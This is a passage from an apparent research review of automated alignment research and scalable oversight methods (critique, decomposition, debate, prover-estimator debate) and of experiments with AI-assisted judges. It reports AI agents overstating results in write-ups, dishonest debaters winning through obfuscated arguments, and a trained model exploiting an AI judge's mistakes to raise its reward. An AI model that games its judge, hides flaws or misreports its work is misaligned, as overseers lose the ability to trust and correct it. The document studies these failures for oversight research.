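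The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues instead dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. It is not clear why the two groups differed, so a judge cannot assume that an AI's report will be biased in a particular direction. Epoch could recognise the exaggeration because it knew how much the human method had achieved, but someone reading an AI's conceptual argument about alignment would have no such figure to compare it with.

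AI systems have improved since these experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw may not last, but there is no good evidence yet that they have disappeared.

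### Choosing what to measure

If agents can improve almost any score people give them, much depends on choosing the right score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. People need to find measures that agents can reliably improve without merely adapting to the test. Chen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

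In *Three types of automated alignment work*, written for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing new measures as conceptual work for the purpose of automation, because there is no reliable way to tell whether a new measure is good. Empirical alignment researchers normally design their own measures, and he thinks this is often the hardest part of their work. The rest of empirical research needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so he expects companies to automate it anyway. This makes it less urgent for people who care about alignment to speed up that automation, and more urgent for them to specify the measures that the agents should optimise.

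To calculate the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers needed correct labels, both to mark the student's answers and to find the ceiling. They had these labels because they chose tasks whose answers people already knew. But the experiment is meant to represent people supervising an AI on questions they can't answer themselves, where nobody could calculate the score. A high PGR on chatbot preferences is therefore evidence about that situation only if what works on known answers also works on unknown ones. Whether it does is a judgement about how similar the two situations are, and an agent can't settle it by raising a score.

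A developer who wanted to use the August study to argue that a model was safe would have to decide that its benchmarks measured the right behaviour, that the model would behave the same way outside the tests, and that the list of ten failures left out nothing important. The unseen benchmarks, the Petri conversations and the larger models provide some evidence on the first two points. The study cannot show that the list is complete, because the agents worked only on failures that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, and that these could still become dangerous in more capable models. They also expect benchmarks to need updating for each model as the tasks become too easy.

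People could ask AI systems to design the measures too. Africa, who reviewed one of the papers for Kirgis and colleagues, argues on his website that AI can help think of ways to formalise a concern but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a formal version captures it. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months, and that funders should support researchers with good judgement rather than extra labour to run experiments. His view fits the evidence from his own review, but he works in the field that would benefit from the advice. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to design their own measures eventually, with the risk that one hidden flaw spreads through later research.

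Optimising a poor measure may also be worse than using none. Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers might become better at reasoning about which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned the systems are. Letting agents optimise the best available measure could then produce a worse system than following the developers' best guess about how to train it. He does not say how developers would know they were in this position. They would have to trust their reasoning over their measurements, and much of the case for empirical research is that people's reasoning about alignment has been unreliable.

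### How much of alignment is conceptual?

Carlsmith's optimism depends on how much of the work is empirical. He thinks people should expect to automate the alignment research they can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, and that a very large amount of this research could help automate the rest, for instance by testing ways to decide when to trust an AI's judgement. He also takes some comfort in the fact that evaluation is a problem in many fields, because companies will put a lot of effort into solving it if it holds up the automation of other valuable work, including research on making AI more capable.

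Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may matter less, and solutions developed for science in general may come too late, after AI systems have begun to improve quickly. A commenter on his essay argues that developers can eventually measure progress in capabilities by things like revenue and chip production, and can try again after a failure. For alignment, people have only their own possibly faulty judgement to rely on, and some failures would be permanent. The commenter concludes that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

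Cotton-Barratt gives conceptual work a larger role than Carlsmith does. He thinks anyone who automated it well would have nearly solved the whole problem, because the resulting systems could work out how to automate everything else and how confident to be in the results. Empirical research and directly training particular models could keep systems safe for a while, perhaps long enough to automate conceptual work well. But he doubts people could be very confident in those methods without better conceptual work, since they might stop working on any new generation of AI. He thinks speeding up the automation of conceptual research would probably be good overall, but he is wary of it because it could contribute to dangerous technologies.

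Wen and colleagues are more hopeful that checkable problems can stand in for the rest. They argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train AI systems on problems that have no score. They are also unsure that research requires the judgement, or "taste", that people say AI lacks. If good taste just means choosing directions that turn out to work, trying many directions may do as well. This is plausible for weak-to-strong supervision, where a wrong direction wastes a few hours and shows up in the score. It does not help with a claim that a new AI system is safe, because in that case people cannot try many versions and keep the ones that worked.

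So the two sides may be answering different questions. Fixing a known fault in an existing model takes little conceptual work once a good benchmark exists, and the August study is fairly strong evidence that agents can do the rest. Assessing overall whether a more capable successor is scheming always takes conceptual work, because someone has to decide what the tests show about situations that nobody can safely create. Bowkis and colleagues consider this the main reason that agents good at experiments would not be enough. That decision might take few hours compared with the experiments, but an error in it could make all of them misleading.

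Kapoor and Narayanan's account of what limits AI progress can be applied here to see how much the conceptual share matters. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a faster component speeds up a whole process. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI makes the checkable part of alignment research 100 times faster. The research as a whole then goes about twice as fast if that part is half of the work, about nine times as fast if it is 90%, and about 50 times as fast if it is 99%. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly experiments and someone who thinks it is half judgement will therefore disagree widely about how much automated researchers can help, even if they agree about what the agents can do.

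Nobody has measured the real share, and it would change over time. Experiments that are easy to run could settle questions that people now have to argue about, making some conceptual work checkable. The agents could also give people more results to interpret, just as AI-written papers have already begun to give them more to read. The calculation covers only speed and assumes that people do their part as well as before. If they hurry to keep up with the agents, more of their judgements will be wrong, and a faster programme could reach a mistaken assessment sooner.

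## How AI help is meant to strengthen a human judge

Suppose a developer claims that a new training method makes a language model honest, meaning that the model does not assert things it takes to be false. The developer's evidence is a test of 2,000 factual questions, on which the model gave false answers to 400 (20%) before training and 100 (5%) afterwards. A judge working alone would have to study the data, the code and the reasoning, and then decide whether the model would also be honest in situations the test did not cover. Critique, decomposition and debate would each give this judge a smaller job, but each can still lead to the wrong verdict.

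### Critique

The judge gives the proposal to a second AI model, the critic, and asks what is wrong with it. The critic might report that 1,200 of the 2,000 test questions also appear in the training data. The judge may not have thought to look for this overlap but can confirm it by comparing two files. If all 100 false answers are among the other 800 questions, the trained model gives false answers to 12.5% of new questions, not 5%.

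The critic might also object that researchers can look up the answer to every question on the test, so the model may have learned to tell the truth only where somebody could catch it lying. The judge can't confirm this by checking a file and has to estimate how likely it is, which is the kind of judgement they wanted help with.

Critique leads to the right verdict only if the critic reports the flaws that matter and the judge can tell real flaws from imaginary ones. The judge also needs to know how often the critic misses a real flaw. Suppose one proposal in ten is sound, and the critic finds a decisive flaw in 80% of the unsound ones and never objects to a sound one. Out of 100 proposals, 28 would pass without objection, and only ten of those (36%) would be sound.

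The critic's success rate can also fall if developers train the other model to satisfy it. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 work on debate and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, compared this to the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained against one opponent of fixed strength quickly becomes a bad player, because it learns tricks that beat only that opponent, and then it loses badly to a strong one. Irving believes, but isn't certain, that AI companies already train models on other models' assessments of their work. He thinks this helps with some tasks that have no clear test of success but "eventually it breaks down".

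### Decomposition

Instead of asking for flaws, the judge can split the question of whether the method makes the model honest into smaller ones:

- Did the model give fewer false answers after training?
- Were the test questions absent from the training data?
- Did the model know the right answers to the questions it got wrong? If not, its false answers were mistakes, not lies.
- Would a model that is honest on these questions also be honest when nobody can check its answers?

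People or AI systems can then split these questions further. An AI can answer the question about training data by running 2,000 small searches, while a person re-checks a few dozen of them. To find out what the model had learned, researchers could ask it the same question in several ways and check whether it ever gives the right answer.

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method based on this principle, called iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. A person first answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI, each working on one part. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the combined answer, a step Carlsmith calls distillation. The new AI then helps with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

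To reach the right conclusion, the judge needs smaller questions that cover everything that matters, correct answers to those questions, and a sound way to combine the answers. A judge who left out the question about answers nobody can check could get three correct answers and still reach the wrong conclusion. Small errors also add up when the conclusion depends on every answer. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, four answers are all correct 81% of the time, and 50 answers only 8% of the time. In iterated amplification, the next AI would also learn to imitate the errors.

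### Debate

In a debate, one AI defends the proposal and another challenges it. A person decides who wins, and the winner earns a reward. The challenger might say that the test was not independent of the training data. The defender answers that the developers removed all duplicates. The challenger then points to one test question and one training example that differ only in punctuation. The judge can decide the debate by comparing those two sentences.

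Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a library of shared code, and then to which version of that library the company runs. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the change.

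If the defender's argument has a million steps, the defender can split it in half and ask the challenger which half contains the mistake. After 20 rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. Developers can also train the two AIs against each other, so the challenger improves along with the defender. This addresses the weakness that Irving illustrated with Go.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues claimed that debate can settle questions too hard for the judge alone. This depends on the honest debater winning when both sides argue as well as possible. They also proved a mathematical version of the claim. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result: debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE for a judge who can only make quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most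 computer scientists believe, many problems outside it.

The formula from the discussion of NP shows how this works: (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c). Suppose the question is whether there is a value of a such that, whatever value b has, some value of c makes the formula true. One debater says yes and chooses a. The other says no and, after seeing a, chooses b. The first debater then chooses c. If a is true, the second debater makes b true, and then c would have to be both true and false. If a is false, the second debater makes b false, and the first part of the formula fails. So the correct answer is no, and the debater who gives it can always win. The judge only has to put three values into the formula. With 100 variables, the judge would check one set of values, while working through every combination could mean checking 2^100 sets.

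Debate matters for alignment because the claim that a model is honest in every situation, like the claim that a logical formula can never be true, probably has no short proof that a judge could check. A debate can still test the claim. If the challenger can't name a situation in which the model lies, the judge has some reason to believe it. The strength of that reason depends on how well the challenger can search, however, and the 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

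The judge must also rule correctly on the last step, not just side with the better speaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade members of the public. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human persuaders had prepared and stood to win £1,000. Two AI debaters would be more evenly matched, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a lying debater can still win by being more convincing than a truthful one. It proposes an alternative based on mediation, in which the two AIs look for their central disagreement, concede what is valid in each other's arguments and narrow the dispute until they resolve it.

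Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' advantage came from producing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This suggests a judge is safer ruling on one short disputed step than on two long speeches about the whole proposal.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what else a safety case based on debate requires. Training must explore widely enough for the debaters to find the good arguments, the human judges must give good answers, and researchers must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Even then, developers would have to keep training the system while it is in use, and the case would cover only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is disastrous.

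### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a false argument so large and complicated that nobody can find its flaw. Beth Barnes discovered the problem in experiments where pairs of people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen it. Each time Barnes found a way for the dishonest debater to cheat, she changed the rules to stop it, until she found one she could not prevent. The dishonest debater would present a long, plausible argument with many parts, one of them wrong, and neither debater knew which. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

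Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number made by multiplying two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A computer can quickly show that this number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its two factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of the ten claims is false. The challenger knows this but can't tell which, and whichever range they pick, the dishonest debater divides it into ten again. The debate ends at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge rules for the wrong side.

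The same could happen with the honesty proposal. Suppose the defender supports it with 500 plausible claims about experiments and the model's inner workings, and one of them is false. A challenger who can't find the false claim has to pick a claim to challenge at random, so the defender wins about 499 debates out of 500. Training on those results would reward the defender for making more arguments of this kind.

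Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight, including iterated amplification, could run into this problem if developers push it beyond the point where people can supervise reliably. An AI may be better at giving evidence for a false claim than at finding the evidence against it, and the claim then wins by default. In an online comment, Irving says later experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, so their good results are only weak evidence that it has gone away.

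One solution is to ban long arguments that only the debaters could work through. In doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2024, the defender must write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For a computer program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater can always win under these rules with reasonable effort, but debate loses its main advantage, which was that nobody had to write out or read the whole argument.

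### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer method gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones, as before. The estimator does not have to find the false one, but only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two go on splitting that claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. Leaving out some scaling factors, the prover earns:

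truth − estimate, if it said that the estimate was too low

estimate − truth, if it said that the estimate was too high

Here, truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover supports the honesty proposal with ten claims, all of them necessary, and one is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and gives the proposal as a whole no chance, which is consistent if exactly one claim is false. The prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the prover earns 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9:

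0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Under the older rules, it would have won nine out of ten debates with the same argument.

Now suppose that all ten claims are true and the prover knows it. An estimator who insists that the proposal is false must give at least one claim a probability of 90% or lower, because otherwise its estimates would contradict each other, and the rules let the prover profit from contradictions. The prover picks that claim, says the estimate is too low, and earns at least 0.1 when the claim turns out to be true.

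In a real debate, the estimator would not know how many claims were false. The main theoretical result is that, under several assumptions, an estimator can still produce probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth, without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

The honest prover must know the correct answer to every smaller claim in its argument. If the AI has only a vague sense that the method makes models honest and can't support it step by step, the guarantee for honest provers does not apply.

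The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't cause large doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability requires that:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10, the maximum for ten claims. An honest prover can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the question. With three splits, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator needs much more computing power to keep a dishonest prover's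 gains below the smaller amount.

The person who judges the last claim must be right, and training must bring both AIs close to their best strategies. If all this holds for all but a very small share of questions, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a target that the developers choose. For an ε of 1%, that is more than 95%. But if only 1% of alignment proposals are sound, the remaining errors could all be false acceptances, and accepted unsound proposals would outnumber the sound ones by about five to one. Developers would therefore need a much smaller ε.

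The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so its failures are mostly false rejections. An estimator can still avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover. Developers who worry most about false acceptances would prefer this kind of error, but they would lose some good proposals, perhaps including theoretical arguments in which every step is essential.

The proof was itself a test of human judgement. The first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because its three authors had defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and their names are now on the July 2026 version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since described a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. This method covers exactly the same class of stable problems, so it still can't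 handle arguments that are true but unstable.

### Questions that stay fuzzy

These guarantees assume that somebody can answer the last, smallest question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, object that splitting a fuzzy question can leave fuzzy parts. In their example, a judge must decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI system is scheming. A mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Existing scalable oversight methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts disagree on questions like this.

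In the honesty example, the hard question is whether the model would also be honest when nobody can check. Irving illustrates the difficulty with Sparrow, a model his team at DeepMind trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying racist things. It did this fairly well. After they trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote racist poems. Counting the model's earlier answers would not have settled how it would behave in the new setting. Debaters arguing about it would have had to rely on comparisons with other models, which judges can weigh differently.

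Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy judgements, since people should distrust any argument that depends on combining many imprecise claims very exactly. That is a good reason to prefer arguments that can survive a few scattered mistakes. Stability helps less if judges are systematically wrong about one type of question, because every claim that depends on it could then be wrong at once. Combining parts whose errors are related is a further problem, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles it well.

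Decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Whether they can do this for the fuzzy tasks in alignment research is an open question, though the honesty proposal suggests that they can, at least in part. Splitting the question lets the judge establish that the test questions leaked into the training data. The judge still has to predict how the model will behave when nobody can check, but this is a narrower question than whether the method works.

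Carlsmith doubts that such help can make up for a large gap in expertise. He imagines giving a new piece of string theory to a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They would struggle to assess it even if someone split the work into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant considerations for them. Professional string theorists might struggle in the same way with superhuman research.

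Some of the work might still divide well into small tasks. A layperson can check whether one line of algebra follows from the line above, just as Lean can check a proof without understanding it. But somebody has to decide whether the algebra describes the right physical situation, and a worker who doesn't know what the symbols mean can't do that, however small the task.

Carlsmith replies that scalable oversight does not have to work for strongly superhuman research at first, because an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts. Critique and debate would then help experts find mistakes in the kind of work they already understand, which seems much easier than raising laypeople to the level of physicists.

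The reply is convincing about the gap in ability but less so about questions that divide the experts themselves, since two equally capable researchers can disagree about what the same honesty experiment shows. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual assumption in theoretical work that people's true preferences fix a correct answer that is hard for people to work out but easy for an AI. That is plausible for a leaked test question, but working out how the model behaves where nobody can check may be no easier for the AI than for the experts.

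### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs they suspected the other would reject, while the listener held up a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superhuman AI, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss how Irving's organisation, Resolution, might make a difference, and then scalable oversight in depth.

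Despite his disagreement, Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods now in use definitely work at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical model. He also doubts that we can learn much about superhuman systems from experiments on present ones. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, while the AI models he has seen lose accuracy after a few turns. He thinks a superintelligent debater would not have this weakness.

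He thinks theory can partly fill this gap. Researchers can write down a model of an AI that is far more capable than its judge, then try to prove that a given form of debate succeeds or fails. Proofs are easy to check, so he expects AI systems to speed up this work more than they speed up experiments. Resolution plans to fund several such lines of research and does not expect all of them to succeed. However, a proof would only show that a method works under the proof's assumptions, and people would still have to judge whether a real AI meets them. For example, the corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate guarantees that honest provers can win if they know the answers to their smaller claims, but it does not show that a superhuman AI arguing about honesty would know them.

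Yudkowsky and Irving seem to differ more about what people can still achieve than about whether today's methods are good enough. Yudkowsky doubts that existing institutions, or anything much like them, could solve the problem. Irving thinks a method that works might exist and researchers might find it, although companies might have to change how they train their models. He expects that such methods may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't work, perhaps 2 to 10 times slower, and that companies racing each other would find them hard to adopt. He therefore wants governments to coordinate a slowdown, and says the right time to begin was some time ago.

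## Experiments on judges with AI help

In most experiments on these methods, the experimenters pick questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They then compare how often the judge is right alone, with one AI adviser, and with a debate between two AI systems or a critique from one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers use this approach, known as "sandwiching", because nobody knows how to measure whether a method gives experts superhuman judgement. They instead measure whether it lifts non-experts to the level of experts.

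Whether debate helps judges more than a single adviser does can depend on who chooses the answer the adviser defends. In many experiments, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser defends whichever answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by always agreeing. If judges always agree with the adviser, a debate that brings them to 70% would therefore do better than an adviser with an assigned answer but worse than one that picks its own.

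Results before 2025 were mixed. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, although the critics sometimes invented problems, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Bowman and colleagues reported the same year that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate comprehension questions about a story. When the debaters were trained to be persuasive, non-expert AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine. Two months later, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton reported results for weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate did not consistently help judges who could see everything the debaters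 could, which suggests that some of the earlier gain came from debaters passing on facts from a text the judge couldn't read.

### Debate against a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. The 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it, assessed factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In others, a single copy defended an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each type, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

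Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final ten-point difference came mostly from people with mainstream views, for whom debate had a 15-point advantage. For the sceptics the advantage was under five points, which could be chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4–10%.

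Judges did badly with a single adviser largely because it was so often wrong. Combining Rahman and colleagues' results for each type of session gives judges an accuracy of about 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as after a debate. The experiment is good evidence that hearing both sides protects people from a misleading adviser, but much weaker evidence that debate is better than asking a good model for its answer.

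*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 507 people judged debates on ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, so they could not learn the debaters' habits.

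People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people who talked to a single adviser with an assigned answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and by design about half of all participants held a false belief about the general topic. The debate group's scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. The rise is statistically significant, but 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. So debate changed minds in the right direction, but the final score is only weak evidence that these judges could tell the true statement from the false one.

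Pooling judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people before the final answer added nothing. Confidence was informative but far from reliable. A little over a quarter of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and one in four of them was wrong.

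The results for AI judges were worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from several companies' models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This is some of the best direct evidence that a second opinion from the same model is less useful than one from a different model.

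Rahman and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. Their AI judges, given human-like personas, scored 78.5% after a debate, higher than the human judges. The two studies used different models, topics and ways of giving judges prior beliefs, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Either way, a developer could not assume that what works for human judges will also work for AI judges, which are much cheaper to run.

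### When the AI is usually right

In practice, the AI that gives advice will probably be right more often than the person it advises. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested judges in that position. In its first study, 192 people answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly, and they knew it was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

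Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Reading both sides made no significant difference overall, though people who did so were right more often on the questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave people much better conditions. It hired 106 freelancers, paid most of them $840 or more, and had each answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The people with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

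Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose as they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation. The AI's list of questions may also have sent them in unhelpful directions, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. Ten other people who used a search engine without AI advice also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much individual skill can matter.

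Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's 2022 experiments. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. A simple strategy could explain much of the original success: people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise trusted the AI. This strategy requires no ability to spot a bad argument, and it would stop working as models improve because it depends on people knowing things that the model does not.

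An AI's verdict can be less useful than the evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The researchers let the AI decide wherever it was confident and sent people the 280 sentences it was least sure of, about 15% of the total. On these sentences, the AI was right about 60% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

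They then tried nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. Accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%, only when people saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts, a very short form of debate, made no difference. When several people checked each difficult sentence using the quotations, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI or people alone.

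The benefit disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters from the same pool. Raters without help had improved, and the quotations no longer made a difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters perform worse.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to tasks closer to alignment, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, and used the most common of three people's answers for each item. One form of help offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts, filled in the parts where the AI had high confidence, and left the rest to the person.

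People's overall accuracy hardly changed with help. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the split task. But they got different items wrong. On the items that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, people were right about 36% of the time without help and about 21% with either form of help. People with help were also more likely to agree with the AI where it was right, which kept the average steady.

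For safety, the lost corrections matter more than the average. People misjudged about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 19% or 15% with it, depending on the method, though they were better at recognising safe plans with help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the difference. Splitting the task may have contributed by leaving people little to do. In one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

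People in the study were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even when they picked the best rules after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Nobody yet has a dependable way of telling when to believe the person over the AI.

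### Debate as a source of rewards

An AI company would want to use a judge's verdicts as training rewards as well as for one-off decisions. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes those verdicts more accurate, using AI judges and no actual training. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden facts to pass on. The study compared this setup with one in which an adviser defended its own solution.

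The researchers gave equal weight to how judges handled correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions. In those three pairings, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

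The successful pairings differed from the failed ones in that the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failed pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony, and checked the solution less than it had without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. If it holds, developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate, but they can measure the critic's ability only on problems where they already know the answers.

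A single critique gave almost the whole benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable improvement. Replies may matter more once a model is learning to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in real training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. All rewards came from the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

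Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the model's accuracy held up for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

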